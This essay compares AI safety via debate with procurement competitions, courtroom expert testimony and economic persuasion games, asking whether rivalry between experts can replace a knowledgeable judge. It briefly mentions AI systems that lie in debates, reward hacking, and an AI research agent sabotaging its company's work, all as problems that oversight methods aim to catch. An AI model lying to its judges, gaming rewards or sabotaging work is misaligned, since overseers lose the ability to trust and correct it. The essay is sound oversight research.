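# Whether Competition Between Experts Can Replace an Expert Judge: AI Debate and Public Procurement

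## AI debate and procurement competition: the shared problem

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two systems argue before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, and the judge picks the winner. Each system has a reason to expose the other's errors, so the judge should not have to find them alone.

Public procurement, in which governments buy goods and services, rests partly on the same hope. Officials buy fighter aircraft, software and research from firms that understand these things far better than they do. Kelman, in *Remaking Federal Procurement*, put US federal purchases at about $200 billion a year around 2001. Contracts then took up 94% of the Department of Energy's budget and 78% of NASA's. When several firms compete, officials can compare their prices and designs, and each firm has a motive to show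 where its offer is better.

In both AI debate and public procurement, someone who is not an expert has to choose between experts. Competition between the experts may make up for what the judge does not know, or it may help only a judge who already knows a good deal.

### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) starts from a limit on learning from human feedback. People can teach a system a task by demonstrating it, or, if they cannot perform it themselves, by recognising when it is done well, as with a backflip by an oddly built robot. But some answers contain flaws too subtle for a person to notice. A second system could point out these flaws, but its objections might also be flawed, and a person might need help judging them. If each objection can be met with a further objection, the result is a debate.

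In the proposed game, two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A judge reads the exchange and decides which agent said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, so whatever raises one agent's chance of winning lowers the other's.

Irving and colleagues give the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which is warmer, and the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob counters that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has no further argument that it expects to change the judge's mind. The judge never needs a full list of considerations about Alaska and Bali, because the rivals pick out the ones that decide the choice. Irving and colleagues compare this with the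 board game Go, where a novice cannot assess a champion's opening move but can watch two champions play on from it and count the score at the end. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a plain-language companion to the paper, compares debate to expert witnesses before a jury.

The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues treated this as an empirical question whose answer could vary by setting. They offered a theoretical result for idealised judges and one small experiment, in which the judge was an image classifier that was shown only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With random pixels, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest agent and a lying agent first declared their answers and then took turns choosing the pixels, the judge chose the honest agent's answer on 88.9% of the images. The classifier was the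 same in both conditions, so the improvement came from better-chosen evidence. Neither agent could fake a pixel, which also mattered.

The idea has since become part of larger arguments about safety. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, outlines a case for trusting an AI research agent inside an AI company not to sabotage the company's work. One of the four key claims in that case is that a system that does well at debate is mostly honest.

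### One debate, from question to verdict

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that illustrates how debate works in practice. For the topic of supersonic aircraft, the researchers wrote two statements about US policy in the 1970s. The true statement is that the policy restricted an existing market for such aircraft, and the false one is that it amounted to exploratory research. A judge with no expertise in the field first picks the statement that seems right and gives a confidence score from 0 to 100.

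Two debaters, both running on Claude Opus 4.5, each receive one statement to defend. Each gets three turns of at most 100 words. Within a round they write at the same time and see only the earlier rounds, because previous work found that judges can favour whoever speaks second. The debaters do not know what the judge believed at the start. After reading the transcript, the judge chooses again and gives a new confidence score, and this second choice is the verdict.

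Debate formats differ in how each side gets its position, which matters for the comparison with procurement. Carro and colleagues make one debater defend a falsehood. In the 2018 design, the agents choose their own answers and may choose the same one. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one system proposes a solution and a second acts as critic. The critic offers no solution of its own but says whether it agrees with the proposal and argues for that view. The judge then rules on the proposal.

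### Consultancy: the same judge with one expert

To measure what the rival contributes, researchers need a condition without one. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy for this purpose. Judges answered questions about short stories they could not read. In a debate, two people who had the story defended opposing answers and could reveal short verified quotations. In a consultancy, one such person defended a single answer, which was wrong half the time, and had twice the space per turn so that the judge saw as much text as in a debate. Judges reached the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. In 52% of the consultancy errors, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence, which an opponent with the same story could have quoted. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, the researchers found no difference between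 debate and consultancy.

Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst case of ordinary AI training, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce whatever they rate highly. A coin toss makes the consultant lie half the time, which can make debate look better than it is. Elasky and colleagues therefore use "open consultancy", in which the lone expert defends the answer it worked out itself. Everyday use of AI is similar, because a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in the position of a consultancy judge (*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, 2026).

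### One procurement competition, from requirement to oversight

Kelman, who ran federal procurement policy from 1993 to 1997, divides the buyer's work into three tasks: deciding what to buy and on what contract terms, selecting the supplier, and administering the contract once it is signed. These tasks require skill, but the buyer doesn't need to know how to make the product. Kelman calls a government with this skill a "smart buyer", a term he takes from the political scientist Donald Kettl.

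Suppose an agency needs a new system for handling benefit claims. It publishes its requirements, the criteria it will use to compare bids, and the relative importance of those criteria. *Subpart 15.3* (2026) of the Federal Acquisition Regulation governs the next steps for negotiated purchases in the United States. A designated official sets up an evaluation team with contracting, legal, technical and other expertise. The team assesses each proposal, and the bidder's ability to carry it out, on the published criteria alone. The agency may then narrow the field and talk with each remaining bidder separately about the weaknesses in its proposal, after which the bidders submit final revisions. The official may draw on other people's analyses but must use their own independent judgment to make the decision.

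US agencies are moving away from that wording. In *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 15*, Koses (2025) told staff of the General Services Administration, a central purchasing agency, to follow a rewritten text from November 2025. Nearly all federal agencies have adopted such interim texts, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*. On September 18, 2026, the government proposed to make the rewrite permanent. The rewrite changes how officials negotiate with bidders, but the statutory ban on disclosing procurement information remains.

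British rules add a step before the contract is signed. Under the UK Government's *Guidance on Assessment Summaries* (2024), each losing bidder whose tender reached the final assessment receives its own scores and the winner's, with reasons for both. Sensitive details about the winner are removed where necessary. The buyer then publishes its decision, and a standstill begins. According to Procurement Pathway's *Procurement Act 2023* guidance, this lasts at least eight working days, during which suppliers can challenge the award. After signing the contract, the buyer still has to make sure the supplier delivers.

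### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

The parts of the two procedures correspond fairly closely.

| AI debate | Procurement competition |
|---|---|
| Question | Requirement |
| Judge | Buyer |
| Debater | Bidder |
| Answer and arguments | Proposal |
| Verdict | Award |
| Reward | Contract |
| Consultancy | Purchase from a sole supplier |

One difference is that a debater's statement about the policy on supersonic aircraft is already true or false, while a bidder promises work that nobody has done yet. A competitor may have good reason to think that the benefits system will arrive two years late, but cannot prove it on the day of the award. American evaluators have to consider past performance in most large purchases, and it offers some evidence, but only from other projects.

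Bidders also rarely see enough of each other's bids to criticise them. US officials may not reveal one bidder's technical solution to another, or its price without permission. In a typical competition, each bidder therefore argues for its own bid without rebutting the others, and the buyer's evaluation team has to criticise the bids itself. The British standstill comes closer to debate, since a losing bidder then has a motive to object and some information about the winner. But this information is incomplete and arrives after the decision, and the bidder's challenge is to the buyer's award.

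In AI debate, the two debaters may be copies of one model. Irving and colleagues wanted this because copies are equally strong, and an agent much stronger than its opponent might tell lies that the opponent cannot refute. But copies also share the same training, so one may well miss the same errors as the other. Competing firms have different engineers and histories, so in this respect procurement looks like a better setting for competition.

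The award then ends the competition. For the years it takes to build the benefits system, the agency deals with one expert who knows more than it does and has an interest in how the work looks. This stage is consultancy, even if the choice of supplier resembled a debate. According to Kelman, the American procurement reforms of the 1990s focused on the earlier tasks and largely ignored contract administration.

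Finally, debates are easy to repeat. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 verdicts from AI judges. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used repeated debates to train one model in both roles. If six of eight judge votes favour the model's answer, the answering role receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic's role 0.25, and training adjusts the model accordingly. Under the 2018 plan, the finished system need not debate once it is in use. Occasional wrong verdicts do little harm in training if honesty wins on average, but predictable mistakes do more because the model can learn to exploit them. An agency that buys one benefits system cannot average over many awards, so a single bad award may leave it with a system that does not work.

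A procurement failure therefore counts against debate only when its cause would also be present in a debate. A competition that went wrong because no bidder could read the winning proposal doesn't count, since debaters can read each other's arguments. But a case where a competitor correctly warned the buyer, and the buyer could not follow the warning, does count, because a debate's judge could have the same difficulty.

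### Substitute or presuppose

Let *e* be the judge's expertise, A₁(*e*) the share of correct decisions when the judge hears one expert, and A₂(*e*) the share when the judge hears two rival experts. Rivalry *substitutes* for expertise if A₂ stays high as *e* falls. Rivalry *presupposes* expertise if its benefit, A₂ − A₁, disappears once *e* falls below some level. The following percentages are invented.

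| Judge | One expert | Two rivals, if rivalry substitutes | Two rivals, if rivalry presupposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Novice | 60% | 88% | 60% |

The expert's row is the same in both cases, so studying expert judges alone would not distinguish them. If the novice scored 70% with two rivals, neither description would fit, because rivalry would add ten points for both judges and the expert would still score twenty points higher than the novice.

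In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, novice judges were right 74% of the time with one expert and 84% with two, so a second expert still helped at that level of expertise. Competition did not fully replace knowledge of the story, since the researchers used questions that every reader with the story and unlimited time had answered correctly. The experiment does not show how less able judges would have done.

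Both descriptions can be true of the same procedure, depending on how expert the judge is. Irving and colleagues argued that above some threshold of judge performance, only the debaters' abilities limit what debate can achieve, but they left open whether people are above that threshold. Much therefore depends on how high the threshold is and what kind of expertise it requires.

### The four premises

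The claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie" combines four conditions, and competition corrects a bad answer or a bad bid only if all four hold. If each held in nine cases out of ten, independently of the others, all four would hold in about two cases out of three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). In the vacation debate, all four must hold for the passport problem to count against Bali.

1. **A rival knows of the flaw.** Alice has to be aware that the passport will not arrive in time.
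2. **The rival gains by exposing it.** Alice has to do better by raising the problem than by keeping quiet.
3. **The rival can show it to the judge.** The judge needs some way to confirm the passport office's delivery times, with the time, skill and evidence available.
4. **The judge then decides correctly.** Having understood the objection, the judge has to give it the right weight, including against Bob's reply about expedited service.

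## What kinds of expertise a judge may need

The last two premises depend on what the judge can do, and a judge may be expert in one respect and ignorant in another. Suppose a county official with no engineering training must choose between two designs for a road bridge. One firm proposes a steel bridge that crosses the river in a single span. The other proposes a cheaper concrete bridge with a pier in the riverbed. The steel firm objects that a flood could wash away the gravel around the pier and undermine it.

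### Five kinds of expertise in one decision

An engineer with *subject knowledge* could calculate how deep a flood would dig into the riverbed and assess the pier without help from either firm, which the official cannot do. People who call a judge a non-expert usually mean that the judge lacks subject knowledge, and Irving and colleagues proposed debate to make up for that.

*Claim-checking* takes less expertise. Suppose the concrete firm's drawings put the foundation four metres below the riverbed, and the steel firm points to a county survey showing that the last big flood dug six metres out of the bed. The official can find both numbers and compare them. The steel firm's claim is checkable, meaning that the judge can confirm or refute it with the time, skill and evidence available. If the firms disagree about which formula best predicts the next flood, the official again cannot tell which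 firm is right.

*Reading motives and silences* requires no engineering knowledge. If the concrete firm has several chances to answer the point about the survey and never does, although a contract is at stake, the official may suspect that it has no good answer. But if neither firm asks whether the crossing needs four lanes, their silence is no evidence that it does, because a wider bridge means a larger contract for whoever wins. Nguyen (2018), in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, draws on the philosopher Sanford Goldberg to explain when silence is informative. People can be confident that no meteor hit a major city yesterday, because they would have heard about it. This inference works only if somebody would have noticed the event and spoken up.

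Before either firm starts work, the official also has to *set the question* by deciding what the bridge is for and how to score the designs. If the criteria reward a low construction price and ignore the cost of repainting steel, both firms will compete on construction price, and could both meet the criteria with a poor bridge. Likewise, a judge in an AI debate who asks which design is cheaper may learn nothing about which is safer, even if the debaters are honest. Judges in the experiments by Michael and colleagues and by Carro and colleagues received ready-made questions, so those experiments did not test this skill.

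Lastly, the official needs the *independence and authority* to act. An official who concludes that the pier is unsafe may still have to accept the lowest bid, or may hope for a job with the concrete firm. Independence and authority depend more on the official's position than on skill, but without them the other four kinds of expertise don't affect the decision. AI training largely removes this problem because the judge's verdict automatically becomes the model's reward.

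The variable *e* in the earlier definitions therefore combines several kinds of expertise. Competition between experts could replace a judge's subject knowledge but still require the judge to check claims. It could also replace both of these and still depend on someone setting the right question.

### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Philosophers have studied the official's position as the novice/two-expert problem. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked whether someone who remains a novice can have good reason to trust one of two disagreeing experts over the other. A novice cannot compare the experts' opinions with their own, as a scientist can when assessing a colleague, because the novice either has no opinions in the field or does not trust them enough. The philosopher John Hardwig had described a layperson's reliance on experts as blind. Goldman listed five sources of evidence that a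 novice could use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other experts' ratings, the experts' interests, and their track records.

Arguments are hard for a novice to use directly. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if the novice has no way of knowing whether it is true, and exoteric if the novice can find out. Many of an expert's premises are esoteric, and a novice will also struggle to judge how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion. But a novice can use arguments indirectly. If one expert rebuts every piece of evidence the other offers, and the other never manages to rebut the first, the novice can infer that the first expert probably knows more about the question and is therefore more likely to be right. Goldman treats this as a fallible sign, and he trusts quick, smooth delivery even less because coaching can produce it.

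Competition between experts helps most here. A judge who hears from only one consultant cannot see how well that consultant's case stands up to rebuttal. A rival can also look for facts that a non-expert can check, such as the depth of the last flood, and point them out to the judge.

The agreement of other experts seems to offer more than it does. Let H be a hypothesis, and let X and Y mean that a first and a second expert believe it. Goldman measures the weight of their joint belief with a ratio, which splits into two parts:

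P(X, Y | H) / P(X, Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not H)]

The first bracket is the weight of the first expert's belief alone, and the second is what the other expert's agreement adds. If the second expert is equally likely to agree with the first whether H is true or false, the second bracket equals one and the agreement adds nothing. As an invented example, suppose the first expert believes H in 80% of cases where it is true and 20% where it is false. A novice who began at even odds should then be 80% confident in H. An independent second expert of the same quality who also believes H raises that to 94%, while one who just repeats the first leaves it at 80%.

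The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice could treat experts as independent until given reason not to. Goldman replied that people who work in one field very often share influences, and that a novice may well know this. His objection is stronger for two copies of one AI model. A judge can't use agreement as evidence when researchers assign the debaters opposite answers. If the debaters choose their own answers and agree, their agreement is evidence only to the extent that the second would have noticed the first one's mistake.

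Knowing experts' interests helps a novice decide whom to trust when those interests differ. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A novice who knows that a drug company paid for a report therefore has a reason to discount it. In a debate or a competition for a contract, both sides want to win, so their interests give no reason to prefer either of them. But because those interests conflict, each side has a motive to look for the other's errors.

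Competition between experts does not change their credentials or track records. Goldman thinks that track records may be a novice's best source of evidence, because a statement that only experts can assess now may later become one that anyone can check. Few people today can say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone in the street there will know. An expert who keeps getting such questions right must have some special way of knowing, and can then vouch for other experts. But a juror cannot leave the courtroom to research a witness's past predictions. A judge also cannot use track records to choose between two copies of one model, because both have the same record. That record can only help the judge decide how far to trust the model.

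Goldman called his own conclusion mixed. Novices are not helpless, but often they will lack the evidence that they need.

### Brewer's coin toss

Scott Brewer, a legal scholar, reached a bleaker conclusion in a 1998 article on scientific testimony in court. Dillon (2018) sets out the argument in *Expertise on Trial* and gives an example adapted from a US Supreme Court case. An electrician who smoked heavily has lung cancer and blames industrial chemicals called PCBs. Two professors of medicine find this plausible, citing studies of mice and a new reading of data on exposed people. If two equally qualified doctors read the same studies and disagree, a judge or jury has to decide who is right.

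Brewer considers four ways lay judges could choose between experts who disagree. They can assess the science themselves, but by assumption they do not understand it. They can look for breaches of general rationality, such as self-contradiction, but few of an expert's errors are that obvious, and mistakes in complex statistics rarely are. They can go by demeanour, but it has no particular connection with whether a claim is justified. Or they can compare credentials, but they need to know which credentials matter, and even then the two sides are often evenly matched. Brewer concludes that when sincere experts with roughly equal credentials disagree, a non-expert will on average choose no better than "by tossing a coin".

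He is concerned with justification as well as accuracy. A court that tossed a coin to decide whether a traffic light had been red would be right about half the time, but nobody would accept its verdict. The underlying complaint is much older. Haack (2001), in *An Epistemologist in the Bramble-Bush*, quotes the American jurist Learned Hand, who observed in 1901 that courts call experts because jurors cannot judge the matter themselves, and then ask the jurors to judge between the experts.

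Brewer's conclusion covers only sincere experts with similar credentials. It also leaves room for Goldman's indirect route, because a judge who follows an exchange can notice which objections went unanswered as well as each expert's demeanour, or how they speak. But an expert may ignore an objection because it is silly, and a fluent one can always say something that sounds like a rebuttal. To tell a real answer from an evasion, the judge may need some of the subject knowledge that the method was meant to replace.

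In the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judges had not read the stories being debated, yet they did far better than chance. This counts against a general version of Brewer's claim. But the stories were in ordinary English and the debaters could quote from them, so the judges could check claims without subject knowledge. The dispute about PCBs may offer nothing comparable to a quotation, and in that dispute Brewer's argument keeps most of its force.

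Some legal scholars think judges could learn enough to evaluate expert evidence better. Beecher-Monas, in *Intellectual Due Process*, argues that all the sciences share certain principles, which judges can use to assess evidence in any field. Judges would have a lot to learn. In a survey of 400 US state judges that Dillon cites, 88% thought it useful to ask whether a scientific claim is falsifiable, meaning that some test could show it to be wrong, but only 6% clearly understood the idea. Ribeiro, in *No Need to Toss a Coin*, rejects the search for a single method, arguing that no criterion or set of criteria settles every conflict between experts because what makes testimony reliable varies with the kind of testimony.

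Brewer would give one person "two hats", legal authority and scientific training. Dillon objects that a general court hears evidence from many sciences, and the judge would need training in each. He proposes that the court as an institution should hold the expertise. On a large ship, several crew members each take the bearing of a different landmark and report it to a plotter, who works out the ship's position, so no single person needs all the knowledge involved. Dillon would similarly create an office within the federal courts whose scientists would decide technical questions before trial and testify during it.

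This proposal keeps Brewer's main point, that sound judgments about science require expertise on the judging side, and changes only who must have it. If Dillon is right, competition between experts still requires someone in the court to know the subject, though not every judge has to.

### Nguyen's outside tests

Whether a novice can choose well also depends on the field. Nguyen calls a field *obvious* if outsiders can recognise success in it. Anyone can test a self-described expert axe-thrower with an axe and a target. Few people can follow an aeronautical engineer's calculations, but planes rarely crash. That is a reason to trust the profession, and therefore its licences and peer review. In a *subtle* field, outsiders have no such test. Nguyen's examples include abstract expressionist painting and number theory, where a good proof and machine-made gibberish look alike to him.

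A subtle field may still have links to an obvious one. Nuclear engineers rely on particle physics, for example, and outsiders can see that reactors work. Nguyen uses the term "cognitive island" for a field with neither a test nor such a link, where only experts can recognise experts. He thinks morality and aesthetics are the most likely cases. The danger is that people choose advisers using the same abilities that may be faulty. Someone with bad moral judgment will pick bad moral advisers, whose advice will then confirm the mistakes. A judge of a debate about such a subject would similarly be drawn to the debater whose arguments fit the judge's existing errors.

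The philosopher Michael Cholbi had gone further and argued that expert moral advice is useless, because those who need it cannot identify the experts and those who can identify them don't need it. Nguyen replies that most people are neither complete novices nor experts. A student whose adviser keeps producing arguments that change the student's mind has good reason to think that the adviser knows more, even in a subtle field. The student has to be able to recognize that the new arguments are better, but not to think of them unaided. A judge in a debate needs a similar ability. This also fits the description of rivalry that presupposes expertise, since the judge needs at least some.

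Nguyen allows that there may be no perfect islands. Isolation comes in degrees, and it can change. Software such as the proof checker Lean now lets outsiders check some work in number theory by verifying formally written proofs step by step. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what people take it to mean, so the expertise still needed is partly in stating the question correctly.

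Outsiders can see that bridges mostly stay up, which is a reason to trust licensed engineers in general. But this does little to help the county official choose between the two designs, because both firms employ licensed engineers. The next great flood would test the difference between the designs, but it may come decades after the contract is awarded. Outside tests help a judge most when they are available before the decision and apply to the particular point in dispute.

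### The smart buyer

Government buyers are organisations, so they can divide expertise among their staff, as Dillon recommends for courts. Donald Kettl, in *Sharing Power* (1993), wrote that a smart buyer has to know what to buy, whom to buy it from and what it has bought. He argued that competition keeps contractors in line only where a working market exists, in answer to the belief that it would do so without much effort from the government. When the government buys something that few firms sell, or that nobody has made before, it needs more knowledge of its own.

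Kettl's three questions nearly match the three tasks that Kelman assigns to the buyer. Deciding what to buy mostly means setting the question. To select a supplier, officials have to check claims and understand what each bidder stands to gain. Administering the contract takes more checking and the authority to reject bad work. The buyer doesn't make the product in any of these tasks, so Kelman does not require the buyer to know how.

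The benefits agency described earlier fits this view well. Its staff know the claimants, the rules and the usual mistakes better than any software firm does, and a good requirement depends on this knowledge. They can also test the finished system, without reading its code, on old claims whose correct payment they already know. In Nguyen's terms, this is an outside test, and the agency can run it before relying on the system.

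Writers on defence tend to ask for more expertise. Jacques Gansler, who ran acquisition at the Pentagon from 1997 to 2001, argued in *Democracy's Arsenal* (2011) that the department needs experienced engineers, programme managers and cost analysts of its own. One reason is that officials in defence need technical knowledge to set the question, which they have to do before any rival has made an argument. An official who asks for an aircraft that is faster, lighter and able to fly further has to know which combinations are possible and what each would cost.

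Kelman and Gansler can both be right about different purchases. A buyer does not need to know how to make a product if it understands its own needs and can test the result early. Both conditions hold for the benefits system. The county official meets only the first, because the county knows its traffic but cannot test a bridge against a flood before paying for it.

Buyers who lack subject knowledge can also hire someone who has it. The county could pay an engineering consultancy to assess the two designs, but it would first have to choose the consultancy, which is a smaller version of the original problem. It would also need someone on its own staff to ask whether the consultancy works for the steel firm too.

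## Economic models: when opposed interests make up for an uninformed judge

The county official could do without an outside consultancy if the rivalry between the two bridge firms brought out all the relevant facts. Economists use persuasion games to study when this happens. Paul Milgrom's survey *What the Seller Won’t Tell You* (2008) defines these as games in which sellers give buyers verifiable information to influence what the buyers do. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts, and found that whether it does depends on how the judge reasons and how far the parties' interests conflict.

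### One seller and a sceptical buyer

Suppose the county also needs an emergency generator, and only one firm sells them. The generator's quality may be low, medium or high, making it worth $10,000, $20,000 or $30,000 to the county, and each level is equally likely. The seller has a test certificate that states the quality. It can show or withhold the certificate, but cannot forge one. The official will pay whatever the generator seems to be worth.

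If the seller shows nothing, the official might offer the average value, $20,000. But a seller with a high-quality generator would then show the certificate and collect $30,000. Silence therefore rules out high quality, and the average value of the two remaining levels is $15,000. A seller with a medium-quality generator now does better by showing its certificate and collecting $20,000. Only low quality is left, so the official should offer a silent seller $10,000. Economists call this unravelling. The official pays the right price for every generator without knowing how to assess one or hearing from a second firm.

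Vague claims don't help the seller either, because the official should assume the lowest quality that the evidence allows. If the seller proves only that the generator is "at least medium", the official should treat it as medium, since a seller with a high-quality generator would have proved more.

To apply this rule, the official has to know which quality levels exist, that the seller wants a high price, and that the seller has a certificate. The economist Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling can stop if the seller may have no evidence. Suppose half of all sellers have no certificate, and the official cannot tell which. Sellers with good certificates still show them. For every three sellers who are silent because they have no certificate, one other is silent to hide proof of low quality. The generators of sellers without certificates are worth $20,000 on average, but the average across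 all silent sellers is $17,500. If the official offers that price, a seller with a bad certificate gains $7,500 by hiding it, even though the official has reasoned correctly.

### A naive buyer and an opposed rival

Now suppose every seller has a certificate again, but the official is naive, believing any certificate but inferring nothing from a seller's silence. The official pays a silent seller $20,000, so a seller with a low-quality generator stays silent and gains $10,000.

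A second firm rents out generators. It has a copy of the certificate and expects more rental business the worse the official thinks of the generator for sale. The rental firm shows the certificate if the generator is of low quality, and the seller shows it if the quality is high. Whatever the official believes at the start, any mistake hurts one of the two firms, and that firm can correct it by showing the certificate.

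| True quality | Sceptical buyer, seller alone | Naive buyer, seller alone | Naive buyer, seller and opposed rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Medium | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Low | $10,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |

Adding a rival raises the naive official's share of correct prices from A₁ = 67% to A₂ = 100%, so in this example rivalry substitutes for expertise. The rival doesn't help the sceptical official, whose share was already 100%.

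This result assumes that the parties can withhold evidence but not fake it, and that for every wrong decision some informed party gains by correcting it. Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica state Milgrom and Roberts's second condition slightly differently. If some party wants the truth known, whatever it is, then everything comes out in the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which each party does the best it can given what the others do.

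Firms can compete fiercely for a contract without meeting the second condition. Both bridge firms, for example, gain from a wider bridge. If both have a traffic forecast showing that two lanes are enough, neither will show it to a naive official who leans towards four. A third firm would have the same reason to withhold it. Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson found that competing firms can similarly keep quiet about hidden costs.

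Milgrom and Roberts therefore concluded that competition is not generally enough if the judge is unsophisticated or ill-informed. It can reduce or remove the judge's need for knowledge and sophistication when the parties' interests are opposed enough, or when the judge tries to serve the parties' own welfare. In other settings, a good decision requires both competition and a sceptical judge. A sceptical official who knew that both firms profit from extra lanes would suspect that neither had produced a forecast because the traffic is light.

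An AI debate with one winner and one loser gives the debaters opposed interests by design, at least over the question the judge has asked. Public buyers can rarely do the same, because they can also change what they buy or buy nothing, and bidders often agree with each other on those choices.

### How little proof is enough

The certificate proves the generator's exact quality, but few real disputes can be settled by a document that conclusive. Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, asked how much proof the result needs. In their model, informed speakers address an uninformed judge in turn and can prove only some of what they claim. They looked for inference rules that lead the judge to the full truth even if the judge knows very little about what the speakers want or how they behave. If the judge knows only that the speakers' preferences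 conflict, surprisingly little proof is enough, because some speaker will always have a reason to correct a mistaken inference.

One reason is that refuting a claim can take less evidence than proving one. *Implementation with Uncertain Evidence* (2022) defines evidence as refuting a claim if nobody could have that evidence if the claim were true. Suppose a generator has no certificate, only the records of a two-hour test and a two-day test. A low-quality generator fails both, a medium-quality one passes only the two-hour test, and a high-quality one passes both.

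The generator is in fact medium. The seller says that it is high. The rental firm produces the record of the failed long test, which refutes this, and says that the generator is low. The seller produces the record of the passed short test, which refutes that, and then says that the generator is medium. The rental firm cannot refute this. Neither record alone proves that the generator is medium, but the official can find the truth by accepting the last claim that nobody refuted, without having to estimate how often sellers bluff.

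The speakers in this example would argue the same way whatever the truth was. Lipman and Seppi (1992) studied parties of this kind, who care about the decision but not about the facts as such, in an earlier working paper, *Partial Provability in Communication Games*. Their examples were trials, lobbying and political debates. AI debaters rewarded only for winning also fit this description.

Refutation becomes harder when evidence is partly a matter of luck. If good generators sometimes fail the long test and bad ones sometimes pass it, a failed test can't refute the claim that a generator is good. *Implementation with Uncertain Evidence* calls a lie nonrefutable when any evidence the parties might hold could also have arisen if the lie were true. The judge then needs the statistical skill to reason from how often each kind of evidence turns up when the claim is true and when it is false.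 Many objections to bids raise this problem, such as a competitor's warning that the benefits system will arrive two years late.

### Faking evidence at a cost

Firms can also exaggerate by commissioning a friendly study or presenting test data selectively, at some expense and some risk to their reputation. *Competition in costly talk* (Vaccari, 2023) models two fully informed parties with opposed interests who can misreport at a cost that rises with the size of the lie.

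In an invented example, the steel and concrete firms both know how many points better the steel bridge is, where a negative number means concrete is better. Each firm reports a number to the official at the same time. The contract is worth 9 to either firm, and misstating the number by *d* points costs *d*². Neither firm will misstate it by more than 3 points, since a larger lie would cost more than the contract is worth. If the reports favour different bridges, the official follows the one further from zero. Vaccari derives this rule for parties with equal stakes and equal costs of lying.

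Suppose the steel bridge is better by 1 point. If the steel firm honestly reports 1, the concrete firm can report −1.5, at a cost of 6.25, and win. The steel firm could prevent this by reporting 2, because the concrete firm would then have to lie by more than 3 points to win. But if the concrete firm expects a report of 2, it has no reason to lie, and then the steel firm has no reason to exaggerate. No fixed pattern is stable, so in equilibrium each firm sometimes tells the truth and sometimes exaggerates, and the official sometimes chooses the worse bridge.

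The official makes mistakes when the two bridges are close in quality. If the steel bridge is better by 4 points, the concrete firm would lose more by submitting a report that even slightly favours concrete than it would gain by winning, and the steel firm wins by telling the truth.

In Vaccari's model, the judge learns everything from opposed parties if they cannot lie, and nothing if lying has no downside for them. When lying is possible but has some downside, there are equilibria in which the judge always decides correctly, but they require the judge to hold the strange belief that an unexpected report came from a party that deliberately damaged its own case.

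Having the firms speak in a set order can solve much of this problem. *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (Vaccari, 2022) models opposed parties who speak publicly and in turn. Suppose the steel firm goes first and reports 1. The official then demands a reply below −2 from the concrete firm. If the steel firm's claim were true, faking that reply would cost the concrete firm more than it would be willing to pay. But if concrete is better by 1 point, the concrete firm can meet the demand at a cost of a little over 1. The steel firm therefore gains nothing by lying, and both firms tell the truth. To set the right demand, the official has to know what the contract is worth to each firm and what lying would cost it, and no order of speaking works if lying is free.

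AI debates mix these cases. The debaters in the digit experiment could not fake a pixel, and Michael and colleagues verified quotations automatically. But a debater can write a false sentence as easily as a true one, so it is deterred from lying only if losing the debate carries a penalty. Human and AI judges also may not set the burden of proof as Vaccari's judge does. A judge who favours the second speaker, a bias that Carro and colleagues guarded against, would undo the benefit of speaking in turn.

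### Making true evidence look false

A party that cannot fake evidence may still be able to discredit its opponent's. The American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth", but soon added that a lawyer can use it to make the truth look false. Fluet and Lanzi (2026), in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, built a model in which cross-examination can have both effects.

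Two parties search for documents and choose which to show to a court. They cannot forge documents, and the court understands each one it sees, but a party may hide damaging ones. The opponent then asks questions meant to suggest that something is missing. These questions sometimes make an honest witness look dishonest and sometimes fail to expose a dishonest one.

In a hypothetical set of 100 similar cases, the plaintiff shows one favourable document and the defendant shows nothing. In 70 the plaintiff is in the right, and in the other 30 the plaintiff is hiding a document that would lose the case. Without cross-examination, the court finds for the plaintiff every time and is wrong in 30 of them.

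Because the defendant wins a tie, the defendant's lawyer wants as many plaintiffs as possible to fail questioning, as long as the court thinks a plaintiff who fails is at least as likely to be dishonest as honest. Suppose 24 of the dishonest plaintiffs and 24 of the honest ones fail. The court finds against all 48 and is wrong about the 24 honest ones. It also wrongly finds for the other 6 dishonest plaintiffs, so it still makes 30 errors, but 24 of them now hurt honest plaintiffs.

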